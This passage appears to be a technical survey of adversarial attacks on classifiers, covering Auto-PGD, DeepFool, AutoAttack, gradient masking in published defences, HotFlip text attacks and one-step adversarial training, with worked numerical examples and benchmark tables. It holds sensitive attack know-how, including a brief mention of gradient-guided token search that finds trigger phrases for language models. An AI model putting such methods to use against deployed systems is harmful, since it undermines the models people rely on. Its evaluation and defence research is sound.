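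In the one-coordinate example with a budget of 0.1, and leaving out momentum, the first step size is 0.2. From δ = 0, the attack jumps to 0.1, then alternates between −0.1 and 0.1. PGD with a fixed step size of 0.2 would continue this way and never reach the peak of the loss. Auto-PGD returns to 0 and halves the step size to 0.1 because only about half of the steps raise the loss. The attack now alternates between 0 and 0.1, where the loss is the same, so no step raises it. The next halving gives 0.05, and one step from 0 lands exactly on the peak.

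Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. The six versions used step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. On the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. Most of the exceptions were networks with gradient masking, meaning that their gradients are of little use to an attacker. For these, the largest step size, 2ε, worked best.

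The choice of loss mattered more than the step-size rule. The table gives the average accuracy of the 43 networks under Auto-PGD and under the PGD version that most often did best, which used momentum and a step size of ε/4.

| Loss | PGD | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Difference of two scores | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| Difference of logits ratio (DLR) | 50.47% | 48.53% |

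The difference loss is the highest score among the wrong labels minus the right label's score. Croce and Hein's DLR loss divides this difference by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change the loss. This matters for networks whose cross-entropy gradient vanishes. Better step sizes lowered average accuracy by 1 or 2 points, while switching from cross-entropy to DLR lowered it by 4 to 5.5 points.

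### DeepFool: linearising the boundary

PGD and its variants raise a loss within a fixed budget. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, instead looked for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and applied the first-order expansion to the decision boundary. For two labels, let f(x) be a score whose sign gives the label, so that the boundary is the set of points where f = 0. Near x,

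f(x + r) ≈ f(x) + ∇f · r

The linearised boundary is where the right-hand side equals zero, so the attacker needs ∇f · r = −f(x). As with the best ℓ2 step, the shortest solution lies along the gradient, and its length is |f(x)|/‖∇f‖₂:

r = −f(x) ∇f / ‖∇f‖₂²

In the two-coordinate classifier from the earlier sections, the score is 0.8 and its gradient is (2, −1). The formula gives r = −(0.8/5) × (2, −1) = (−0.32, 0.16), whose length matches the exact ℓ2 distance of 0.358 given earlier.

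For a curved boundary, DeepFool takes this step, linearises again at the new point and repeats until the label changes. With one coordinate, this is Newton's method for finding a root. Take f(δ) = 1 − 6δ + 5δ², which reaches zero at δ = 0.2. The steps lead from 0 to 0.1667, 0.1987 and 0.2000. They approach the boundary quickly but never quite cross it, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1.02 to make sure the label changes. If the score curves the other way, the first step overshoots. For f(δ) = 1 − 4δ − 5δ², which also reaches zero at 0.2, it goes to 0.25. The label has then changed, so the attack stops with a perturbation a quarter larger than necessary.

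With more than two labels, DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary with each wrong label and steps towards the nearest. Let f′ₖ be the score of label k minus the score of the original label, and w′ₖ the gradient of that difference. The attack picks the label with the smallest |f′ₖ|/‖w′ₖ‖₂ and takes the step

r = |f′ₖ| w′ₖ / ‖w′ₖ‖₂²

For other norms, the distance uses the dual norm of w′ₖ instead of ‖w′ₖ‖₂. For ℓ∞, the distance is |f′ₖ|/‖w′ₖ‖₁, and the step changes every coordinate by this amount, with the sign of the corresponding entry of w′ₖ.

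This rule solves the earlier three-label example in which FGSM failed with a budget of 0.1. Label A led B by 0.30 and C by 0.55, and the gradients of the two differences were (2, −2) and (−5, 0). The ℓ∞ distances are 0.30/4 = 0.075 for B and 0.55/5 = 0.11 for C. DeepFool therefore chooses B and changes the label with the perturbation (0.075, −0.075). However, DeepFool needs the gradient of every label's score at each step, whereas PGD needs only one gradient.

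Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the two approaches by dividing the ℓ2 length of each perturbation by that of the picture. For FGSM, they used the smallest budget that fooled the network on 90% of pictures.

| Network | Data | DeepFool | FGSM | Time per picture, DeepFool | Time per picture, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 0.20 | 1.0 | 110 ms | 20 ms |
| Network in Network | CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.12 | 1,100 ms | 180 ms |
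| CaffeNet | ImageNet | 0.0027 | 0.035 | 510 ms | 50 ms |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 0.0019 | 0.047 | 800 ms | 80 ms |

The gap partly reflects the choice of measure. DeepFool minimises the ℓ2 length, while FGSM's sign step makes it as large as an ℓ∞ budget allows. FGSM also had to use the same budget for every picture, although some are much easier to fool than others. These differences probably don't explain all of the 25-fold gap on GoogLeNet. DeepFool doesn't guarantee the smallest perturbation, because it chooses the nearest linearised boundary at each step and never revises earlier steps.

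### Using second derivatives

Recomputing the gradient reveals curvature only after the attack has moved. An attacker could instead calculate the curvature at the start and use it to choose the step. In the one-coordinate example, dividing the slope of 2 by the curvature of 40 gives the peak at δ = 0.05 in one step.

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *TEAM*, built an attack on this idea. Let f be the score or probability of the true label and H the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the input. Their attack minimises the quadratic approximation

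f(x) + ∇f · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ C. They add the constraint to the function with a multiplier λ and solve the dual problem, which means maximising over λ the lowest value that any δ can reach. For an ℓ2 budget, a solution on the edge of the allowed set satisfies (H + λI)δ = −∇f, with λ chosen so that δ has length C. If H is zero, this is the ordinary step against the gradient. The attack starts with C = 0.5 and increases it by 0.1 until the label changes.

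In an earlier version of the paper, Qian and colleagues argued that first-order attacks such as FGSM and DeepFool tend to get stuck at local optima, and that the quadratic approximation would avoid this. The approximation is easier to optimise than the network, but its optimum is only as good as the approximation, which gets less accurate further from x.

The main obstacle is the size of H. For an input with d values, H has d² entries, and computing them all takes roughly d products of H with a vector, each of which takes about as much compute as a few gradients.

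| Input | Values, d | Entries in H | Memory at 4 bytes per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 614,656 | 2.5 MB |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 9.4 million | 38 MB |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 22.7 billion | 91 GB |

The full Hessian H for one CIFAR-10 image takes more compute than 1,000 steps of PGD, and computing it for an ImageNet image is infeasible.

To save compute, Qian and colleagues also tried the Gauss–Newton method, which replaces H with the product ∇f∇fᵀ. They report that this version doesn't find perturbations as small as the full one does. The algebra explains why. The product ∇f∇fᵀ contains no second derivatives and has only one nonzero eigenvalue, whose direction is the gradient. If c is a small positive number, added to make the matrix invertible, the resulting step is

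−(∇f∇fᵀ + cI)⁻¹ ∇f · f(x) = −f(x) ∇f / (‖∇f‖₂² + c)

As c goes to zero, this becomes DeepFool's step for two labels. (The paper sets c to minus the smallest eigenvalue of ∇f∇fᵀ. That eigenvalue is zero, so the correction adds nothing and the matrix has no inverse.)

For targeted attacks, Qian and colleagues compared the full version of their second-order attack with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which minimises the size of the perturbation plus a penalty for not reaching the target label. The second-order attack's perturbations had an average ℓ2 size of 1.84 on MNIST, against 2.21 for Carlini–Wagner, and 0.70 against 0.75 on CIFAR-10. It also succeeded slightly more often. These are modest gains on small networks with two convolutional layers. Qian and colleagues also fixed the penalty weight at 1, although the Carlini–Wagner attack normally searches for the best value.

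Both networks had a layer of sigmoid units before the output, which gave their scores curvature that a second-order attack can use. In a network with only ReLU units, second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so the quadratic approximation of a score is the same as the linear one and leaves out the kinks where the gradient changes. PGD computes one more gradient after each step, so its direction changes as soon as a step crosses a kink.

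### AutoAttack: combining different attacks

Every attack discussed so far can fail on some networks, so Croce and Hein combined four into a standard test called AutoAttack:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with one run of 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD on a targeted version of the DLR loss, with one run of 100 steps for each of nine target labels. These are the wrong labels with the highest scores, or all the wrong labels on a ten-label dataset.
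- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation by linearising the decision boundary, as DeepFool does, again with nine targets and 100 steps for each.
- Square Attack, which changes the picture at random and keeps changes that help, for up to 5,000 queries. It uses the model's scores but no gradients.

A picture counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. A picture that survives has been through 1,900 gradient-based steps as well as the random search. The settings are the same for every network, so researchers can't make their own defence look better by tuning the attack badly.

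Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks with no random components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of them. The reduction was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. For the other network, AutoAttack's result was 0.03 points higher than the published figure, which came from a PGD variant with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

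The table shows four of these networks: the two by Mądry and colleagues, and two defences, labelled A and B, that other groups published in 2020.

| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% | 89.62% |
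| Defence A, CIFAR-10 | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Defence B, CIFAR-10 | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

Attacking defence A with cross-entropy left accuracy at 89.48%, while the same kind of gradient steps on the DLR loss reduced it to zero. Robustness to PGD on one loss therefore does not imply robustness to all first-order attacks, unless the attacker can choose the loss. For defence B, FAB did not fool the network on any picture, and random search did better than every gradient attack. Accuracy under all the attacks combined is often lower than under any single attack because different attacks succeed on different pictures.

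The conjecture by Mądry and colleagues held up much better on their own networks. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack brought accuracy only 3 points below the reported figure. On MNIST, the drop was about 1 point, mostly from Square Attack, which is not a first-order method.

The most robust CIFAR-10 network in the 2020 test kept 59.53% accuracy at ε = 8/255. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim that it finds every adversarial example.

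### How the attacks compare under equal conditions

Papers that propose a new attack usually report that it beats earlier ones, but they use different networks, settings and amounts of compute. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks under the same conditions. Each attack could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per picture, about 1,000 gradient steps. The targets were five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks, some undefended. For attacks with a fixed perturbation budget, the researchers searched for the smallest ε at which the attack succeeded.

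They plotted each network's accuracy against the size of the perturbation and measured the area under the curve. A stronger attack makes accuracy fall sooner and so leaves a smaller area. As a reference, they took the smallest perturbation that any of the attacks had found for each picture. An attack's optimality score is

(B − A) / (B − A*)

where A is the area for the attack, A* the area for the reference, and B the area if accuracy never fell from its value on unaltered pictures. If B is 0.09, A* is 0.03 and A is 0.045, the score is 0.045/0.06 = 75%. An attack that always matched the best known perturbation would score 100%. The true minimum may be smaller still, so even that would not prove that the attack is optimal.

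The table gives results for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, averaged over the five networks.

| Attack | Optimality | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, original code | 97.5% | 775 | 755 |
| Basic iterative method, Foolbox | 94.6% | 999 | 989 |
| Auto-PGD, ART library | 77.5% | 1,037 | 504 |
| FGSM, weakest of five similar versions | 62.9% | 40 | 20 |
| DeepFool, Foolbox | 46.8% | 129 | 128 |

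With enough steps and a search over ε, the basic iterative method came within 3 points of Auto-PGD. The difference between one step and many was far larger. No attack that ranked first for any norm used a fixed step size, and nearly all the highly ranked ones normalised the gradient so that its length didn't affect the step size. DeepFool's low score fits how it works, since it stops as soon as the label changes and leaves most of its allowed passes unused. Other attacks use the remaining passes to reduce the perturbation.

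The choice of software could matter more than the choice of algorithm. For ℓ1 attacks on CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% with its original code and about 26% in ART. ART restarts the attack five times by default, which used up the passes before the search could reach small budgets. For ℓ∞ attacks on ImageNet, the original code scored 39.1%, while the version in another library, AdvLib, scored 97%. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the original code used cross-entropy, while AdvLib used the DLR loss. They also found programming errors that made some attacks crash, including the TorchAttacks version of DeepFool.

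No attack scored 100% for any norm, so even the best attack missed smaller perturbations that others found. Cinà and colleagues take this as support for combining attacks, as AutoAttack does. Their benchmark compares only untargeted attacks on image classifiers, run with each library's default settings, so a poorly ranked implementation might do better after tuning.

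## Models and inputs for which the gradient is a poor guide

More gradient steps don't help an attacker if the gradient at each step is zero, random or misleading. The attack then fails, and the model looks robust even if adversarial examples exist well within the perturbation limit.

### Saturation: a gradient that rounds to zero

For the logistic loss, the derivative with respect to the score z is p − y, where p = σ(z) is the probability of label 1 and y is 1 or 0. If the true label is 1 and the score is 40, p is only 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ below 1. The nearest 32-bit floating-point number below 1 is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ away, so p is rounded to 1 and p − y is computed as 0. This rounding begins at a score of about 17.

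Multiplying the weights of the two-coordinate classifier by 50 raises its score from 0.8 to 40. Every derivative becomes 0, and because sign(0) = 0, FGSM returns the original input. The label still changes at ε = 0.267, as before. PGD also stays where it started, unless a random start brings the score below 17. With ε = 0.3 and no limits on the pixel values, about 14% of random starts do.

A 32-bit number can hold a derivative as small as 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, but subtracting y from a rounded p loses it. Networks with a separate score for each label preserve the derivative at larger score leads, because the derivative with respect to a wrong label's score is that label's probability, which requires no subtraction. This derivative loses precision when the right label's score leads by about 87, where the wrong label's probability drops below 10⁻³⁸, roughly the smallest number that 32-bit arithmetic stores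 at full precision.

Defensive distillation produces leads of this size. The defender trains a network whose scores are divided by a "temperature" T, such as 100, before they become probabilities. A second network of the same shape then learns to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature. To produce confident probabilities despite the division, it has to learn scores about 100 times larger than usual. At test time the defender sets T back to 1, but the large scores remain. In the first tests, the defence cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

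Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, traced this apparent success to rounding. The absolute scores of an ordinary network added up to 5.8 on average, and those of a distilled network to 482. Their attack avoids the problem by working with the raw scores Z instead of the probabilities. For a target label t, it minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ)

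The function f measures how far the target's score is below the highest other score. Its gradient is the difference between the gradients of these two scores, and it doesn't shrink when the scores grow. The constant κ sets how far ahead the target's score must get before f stops decreasing. A binary search finds a suitable c, and a change of variables, xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh wᵢ + 1), keeps every pixel between 0 and 1 while the optimiser adjusts w freely.

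The attack succeeded against the distilled networks on every picture. The average ℓ2 perturbation needed was 2.2 on MNIST, compared with 1.76 for an ordinary network, and 0.60 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.33. Distillation therefore made the networks somewhat harder to fool, especially on CIFAR-10, but gave far less protection than the 0.5% figure suggested. On MNIST, the distillation temperature had almost no correlation with the size of the perturbation.

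Two other methods broke the defence. Dividing the scores by T before computing the loss made the old L-BFGS attack work again. FGSM still failed after the same correction, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. Adversarial examples from an ordinary network also fooled the distilled one nearly every time, provided that κ was 40, which made the ordinary network misclassify them with high confidence.

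Saturation can also occur without any defence. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained networks to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. The gradient was exactly zero for one mark, with scores of 49.2 and −48.6 for the two classes, but nonzero for a similar mark with scores of 18.5 and −18.1. One network, a ResNet-20 trained on plain empty and filled bubbles, had a zero gradient at the first PGD step for all 1,000 test bubbles.

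They then ran Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and with the difference between the two raw scores. The table shows accuracy on bubbles that each network had originally classified correctly.

| Network | Loss | ε = 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, plain bubbles | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-20, plain bubbles | Raw scores | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |
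| ResNet-20, with ambiguous marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-20, with ambiguous marks | Raw scores | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A budget of 255/255 lets the attacker replace the picture with any other, so 100% accuracy there must mean the attack failed. The first network kept its 99.5% accuracy at 16/255 under the better loss, so part of its apparent robustness may be real. The two losses gave identical results for a linear support vector machine, which had no zero gradients on these bubbles.

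### Processing that blocks or randomises the gradient

The 2016 paper *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* illustrates gradient masking with a nearest-neighbour classifier. This classifier gives an input the label of the most similar training example, so it has no useful gradient. An attacker can't find the harmful directions by differentiating such a model, but changing the input in one of those directions still causes an error.

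Rounding is a simple way to mask a gradient. Suppose a defence rounds every input value to the nearest multiple of 0.1 before classification. The rounding function is flat between its jumps, so its derivative there is zero, and backpropagation returns a zero input gradient for the whole model. But rounding can magnify a perturbation. It turns the input (0.46, 0.24) into (0.5, 0.2) and the slightly different input (0.44, 0.26) into (0.4, 0.3), so a change of 0.02 in each value becomes a change of 0.1.

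Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attack such defences by replacing the backward pass. The forward pass runs the real defence g and then the classifier f. On the way back, the attacker substitutes the derivative of a similar smooth function. Rounding changes its input only slightly, so the identity function will do, and the estimate becomes

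∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

In the example, the attacker uses the gradient at (0.5, 0.2). For the original two-coordinate classifier, this gradient is (−0.62, 0.31), which has the correct signs.

The substitution belongs only in the backward pass. If the attacker also replaces g in the forward pass, the attack optimises against a different model. Athalye and colleagues found this many times less effective against one defence and useless against another. Even when done properly, the method often needs more steps, because each gradient is slightly wrong.

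Defences can also randomise the input or the network, so that the gradient differs from one run to the next. The attacker can then maximise the average loss over the randomness, a method called expectation over transformation. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker runs the model several times on the same input and averages the gradients.

Suppose each derivative has a true average of 0.1 and a random part with a standard deviation of 0.5. A single run gives the right sign 58% of the time. Averaging 10 runs raises this to 74%, and averaging 100 runs raises it to 98%. If all the derivatives are alike, the expected first-order gain from a sign step is 16% of the maximum with one run, 47% with 10 runs, and 95% with 100.

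One defence resized each picture at random and padded it with zeros at a random position, which gives 12,528 possible patterns. Its developers called an attack over a much larger set of random patterns "computationally impossible". Their own strongest attack left accuracy at 32.8%. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% by averaging gradients over random samples of the patterns.

### Nine defences from one conference

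That defence was one of nine that Athalye and colleagues tested. All nine came from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Their designers claimed that they withstood white-box attacks but offered no mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, where the defence's own design causes the masking. The new attacks defeated six of these seven completely and one partially, within the budgets the designers had chosen.

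| Defence | Main obstacle for the attacker | Accuracy first reported | Accuracy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros) | Not differentiable | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations, such as JPEG compression | Not differentiable, some random | Over 60% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | Not differentiable | – | 5% |
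| Stochastic activation pruning (switches off random units) | Random | – | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (moves the picture towards more typical ones) | Long chain of computations | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN (replaces the picture with a generated one) | Long chain of computations | – | 55% |
| Training on PGD examples | None | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | 16% | 15% |

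The datasets and budgets differ between rows, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. The attack on the detector didn't need to differentiate it, because adversarial examples that an ordinary classifier misclassified with high confidence already got past the detector.

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN run a long optimisation for every picture. Backpropagating through all its steps multiplies many derivatives together, and the product can shrink towards zero or grow without limit. Replacing the backward pass avoided this problem for PixelDefend. For Defense-GAN, Athalye and colleagues searched for adversarial examples among the pictures its generator can produce. A perfect version of the defence would leave these examples unchanged, so its accuracy would be 0%. The real version alters them slightly, which spoils the attack. Replacing the backward pass succeeded on only 45% of pictures,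 and Defense-GAN was the only defence they partly broke.

Adding thermometer encoding to training on adversarial examples made the network less robust than that training alone. The encoding's developers reported 80% accuracy under attack for the combination, but the new attack cut this to 30%, while the same kind of training without the encoding kept about 50%. Their own results had already given reason to doubt the 80% figure. Examples made on another network had lowered accuracy to 67%, and an attack with full access to the defended network should have done at least as much damage.

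This is one of five warning signs of masking in the paper:

- One-step attacks do better than iterated ones. The iterated attack is probably stuck.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks, which have strictly more information.
- An attack with an unlimited budget doesn't succeed on every picture.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
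- A larger budget doesn't increase the success rate.

The ballot networks showed the third and fifth signs. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* had found the second in an MNIST network trained on one-step attacks. Steps along the network's own gradient fooled it on 10.1% of pictures at ε = 0.3, while examples made on a surrogate fooled it on 38.5%. The next section discusses how training on one-step attacks causes masking. Athalye and colleagues warn that the five signs may not cover every case of masking.

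### Flat and rough loss surfaces

A correctly computed gradient can still be misleading. Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from ordinary pictures to adversarial ones and found that the target's score changed almost linearly, so the target's probability followed an S-shaped curve, flat at first and steep later. For one objective that depended on the probabilities, the average gradient was about one millionth at the original picture and one half at the nearest adversarial example. An attacker who looked only at the gradient at the original picture would have greatly underestimated the danger.

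Other surfaces are rough. Suppose that changing one input coordinate by δ changes the loss by

5δ + 0.02 sin(2000δ)

The loss rises by about 0.48 over a budget of 0.1, but ripples on this upward trend make the slope, 5 + 40 cos(2000δ), negative over 46% of the range. Small gradient steps get stuck on the nearest ripple. An attacker who instead compares the loss at two points 0.02 apart always finds the right direction, because the trend adds 0.1 over that distance and the ripples can subtract at most 0.04.

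Many gradient-free attacks use such comparisons. One of them, SPSA, adds a random pattern of small positive and negative changes to all the pixels at once, then subtracts the same pattern from the original picture, and estimates the slope from the difference between the two losses. It averages over many patterns to separate the pixels' effects. If all 3,072 derivatives of a CIFAR-10 picture have the same size, SPSA needs about 3,000 patterns, or 6,000 forward passes, before the estimate for each pixel is as large as its noise. Other gradient-free attacks, such as the Boundary attack, need only the model's predicted label.

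These checks can also miss masking. If a saturated model returns probabilities of exactly 1 and 0, small changes to the input leave the outputs identical, so an attack that relies on those probabilities gets no signal either. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) adds that black-box attacks take a lot of compute and depend heavily on their settings, and proposes treating masking as a matter of degree. *REGroup* (2020) concludes from SPSA and two other gradient-free attacks that its defence doesn't mask gradients, but given these limits, that evidence is useful but incomplete.

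Robustness scores computed from gradients can fail for the same reason as gradient-based attacks. CLEVER, one such score, uses the gradients at sampled points near an input to estimate the smallest perturbation that could fool the model. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) illustrates the problem with a staircase function. The function's gradient is zero on every step, so sampling misses the jumps. CLEVER can therefore overestimate the perturbation needed, which means its score is not a safe lower limit.

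Researchers can also plot the loss over a small region around a picture, for example along the gradient and along a random direction. Spikes, or a flat area that ends in an abrupt change, suggest gradient masking. A smooth plot is weaker evidence against it, since the plot covers only two directions out of thousands.

### Masking in recent evaluations

Gradient masking has remained a problem since 2018. "Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence from 2024, combines predictions from several layers of a network, using noisy copies of the picture at different resolutions. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found severe masking from both the randomness and the way the defence combines its predictions. Standard remedies for masking lowered robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48%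 to 14% on CIFAR-100. The first version of this re-evaluation itself had a bug that allowed perturbations ten times too large.

Similar defences can differ in whether they rely on gradient masking. *Keep It Real* (2025) tests defences that compress and reconstruct a picture to remove the perturbation. Hyperprior did well against attacks that used gradients computed through the defence, but its robust accuracy collapsed when the attacker replaced the backward pass. A version of CRDR tuned to produce realistic pictures held up across the attacks. True gradients were the best or nearly the best way to attack it, as expected without masking. At ε = 16/255, however, replacing the backward pass sometimes worked better, so even this model may mask its gradients somewhat at larger budgets.

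Diffusion-based purification has needed several rounds of re-evaluation. These defences add noise to a picture, then use a generative model to remove it over dozens of steps. Storing every step to compute an exact gradient takes a lot of memory, so the original test of DiffPure, a well-known example, used an approximation. *ADBM* (2024) reports that later researchers found this test flawed, but that one of the replacements still didn't compute the full gradient and another used too few attack steps or random samples. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) used exact gradients averaged over the randomness and found that DiffPure and a similar defence did worse than their developers had claimed.

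A replaced backward pass is best seen as a substitute for a gradient that the attacker can't compute. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) reports that many developers of such defences had instead treated it as the strongest possible test. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, still lists gradient masking as unresolved and finds no single procedure that covers deterministic, random, multimodal and agent-based systems.

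Averaging removes noise but not a constant error. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) bases a defence on this, shifting the model's outputs so that they consistently point attackers in a wrong direction. The paper reports that this defence did better than two earlier ones against two adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind. The defence's developers ran the test themselves, and they acknowledge that it doesn't prove their explanation.

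Similar errors occur in research on model inversion, where an attacker tries to reconstruct a model's training data. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) finds that developers had changed the gradients these attacks depend on but kept testing with fixed attacks and settings. With simple adjustments, the attacks recovered substantially more private information. These studies each examine a few defences, so they show that masking still misleads evaluators but don't give a failure rate for the field.

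### Text cannot move a little

With text, even a perfectly accurate gradient may be a poor guide, because an attacker can't change a letter by a small amount. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) applies the first-order expansion to whole-character swaps. It represents each character as a one-hot vector, which has an entry for every character in the alphabet, with a 1 for the character present and 0 for the rest.

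Replacing character a with character b at position i changes two entries. The entry for a falls from 1 to 0, and the entry for b rises from 0 to 1. The perturbation δ is therefore −1 in one place, +1 in another and 0 elsewhere, so the linear term ∇L · δ reduces to

∂L/∂xᵢ(b) − ∂L/∂xᵢ(a)

where xᵢ(b) is the entry for b at position i. One forward and one backward pass give this estimate for every possible swap. For a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70, there are 200 × 69 = 13,800 swaps, and computing the exact loss for each would take 13,800 forward passes.

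Every character swap has an ℓ2 size of √2, so the attacker can't shrink the remainder by taking a smaller step. Suppose the network converts each character to a single number, and changing that number by u changes the loss by 2u − 3u². Swapping in character b would change the number by 0.3, and swapping in character c would change it by 0.8.

| Swap | Estimated change in loss | True change |
|---|---|---|
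| a to b | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| a to c | 1.6 | −0.32 |

The estimate favours c, even though c makes the classifier more confident in the right label. An attacker should therefore use the gradient only to shortlist candidates, then run the model on each and keep the one with the highest true loss. Checking the best 50 of the 13,800 swaps this way takes just 50 forward passes. Re-scoring can't recover a good swap that the estimate ranked too low to make the shortlist, so a longer shortlist is less likely to miss one.

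Ebrahimi and colleagues reduce the error by recomputing the gradient after each swap. Their beam search keeps the ten most promising sequences of changes at each stage, but it ranks them by the sum of their estimates instead of the true loss. Because insertions and deletions shift all the later characters in a word, they are treated as series of swaps.

They tested the attack on a character-level network that sorts news stories into four topics. Changing at most 10% of the characters, the attack fooled the network on more than 90% of the texts, even when they counted only errors made with at least 90% confidence. At a confidence threshold of 50%, it changed 4.2% of the characters on average. In one story, replacing "mood" with "mooP" changed the label from world news to science and technology. People's median accuracy was 85.7% on the altered texts and 87.5% on the originals, so the changes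 rarely hid the meaning.

Whole words are harder to swap without changing what a text means. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only replacements with the same part of speech and a similar vector in the model, and excluded common function words. Under these rules, one or two swaps fooled a classifier of film reviews on 41 texts, or 2% of those it had classified correctly. In some cases, the attack made the classifier label a negative review as positive by replacing "good" with "terrific", which arguably changes the sentence more than a misspelling does. Later attacks on language models similarly use gradients to search for tokens, the words or word fragments that these models process. Some of these attacks find trigger phrases that work across many inputs.

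## Training on one-step attacks, and why it can collapse

Defenders can use attacks too. In adversarial training, they perturb each batch of training examples using the current weights, then update the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed examples. They are looking for weights that minimise

Σ max L(x + δ, y), with each maximum taken over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where the sum runs over the training examples. Nobody can compute these maxima exactly for a deep network, so an attack has to approximate them. PGD with N steps adds N forward and backward passes to each weight update, whereas FGSM adds one and so roughly doubles the compute of ordinary training. The risk is that a network trained on FGSM examples resists only FGSM.

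### One-step training as a gradient penalty

Suppose the training loss gives equal weight to each original example and its perturbed copy:

½L(x) + ½L(x + δ)

For the best one-step perturbation, the first-order expansion gives L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε‖∇L‖_q, where ‖∇L‖_q is the dual norm. Substituting this gives

½L(x) + ½(L(x) + ε‖∇L‖_q) = L(x) + (ε/2)‖∇L‖_q

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that, to first order, half-and-half training adds ε/2 times the dual norm of the input gradient to the loss. The dual norm is the ℓ1 norm for FGSM and the ℓ2 norm for the ℓ2 step. Training only on perturbed examples doubles the penalty's weight to ε.

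In the two-coordinate classifier with ε = 0.1, the loss is 0.371 on the original input and 0.474 after the FGSM step, so the mixed loss is 0.423. The penalty formula gives 0.371 + 0.05 × 0.93 = 0.418. The gap of 0.005 is half the remainder.

The equivalence also holds for the weight updates. During an update, FGSM training treats δ = ε · sign(∇L) as fixed, so the derivative of δ · ∇L with respect to the weights w is ε Σᵢ sign(∂ᵢL) ∂(∂ᵢL)/∂w. This equals the derivative of ε‖∇L‖₁ with respect to w wherever no ∂ᵢL is zero. To first order, ignoring how the signs depend on the weights therefore doesn't change the update.

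Drucker and LeCun proposed a gradient penalty in 1991, long before work on adversarial examples, to help networks generalise to new data. They called it double backpropagation because training has to differentiate the input gradient again, with respect to the weights. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues equate this penalty with training on ℓ2 attacks. One-step training avoids the second differentiation by estimating the penalty from the difference between two losses, L(x + δ) − L(x).

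Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 support the equivalence. At each strength ε, training on one-step attacks and training with the matching penalty gave nearly the same gradient norms, vulnerability and accuracy. Penalising the gradient's ℓ1 norm also reduced its ℓ2 norm, and the two norms were almost proportional across networks. However, these tests used a small budget, and the equivalence holds only when the remainder is small.

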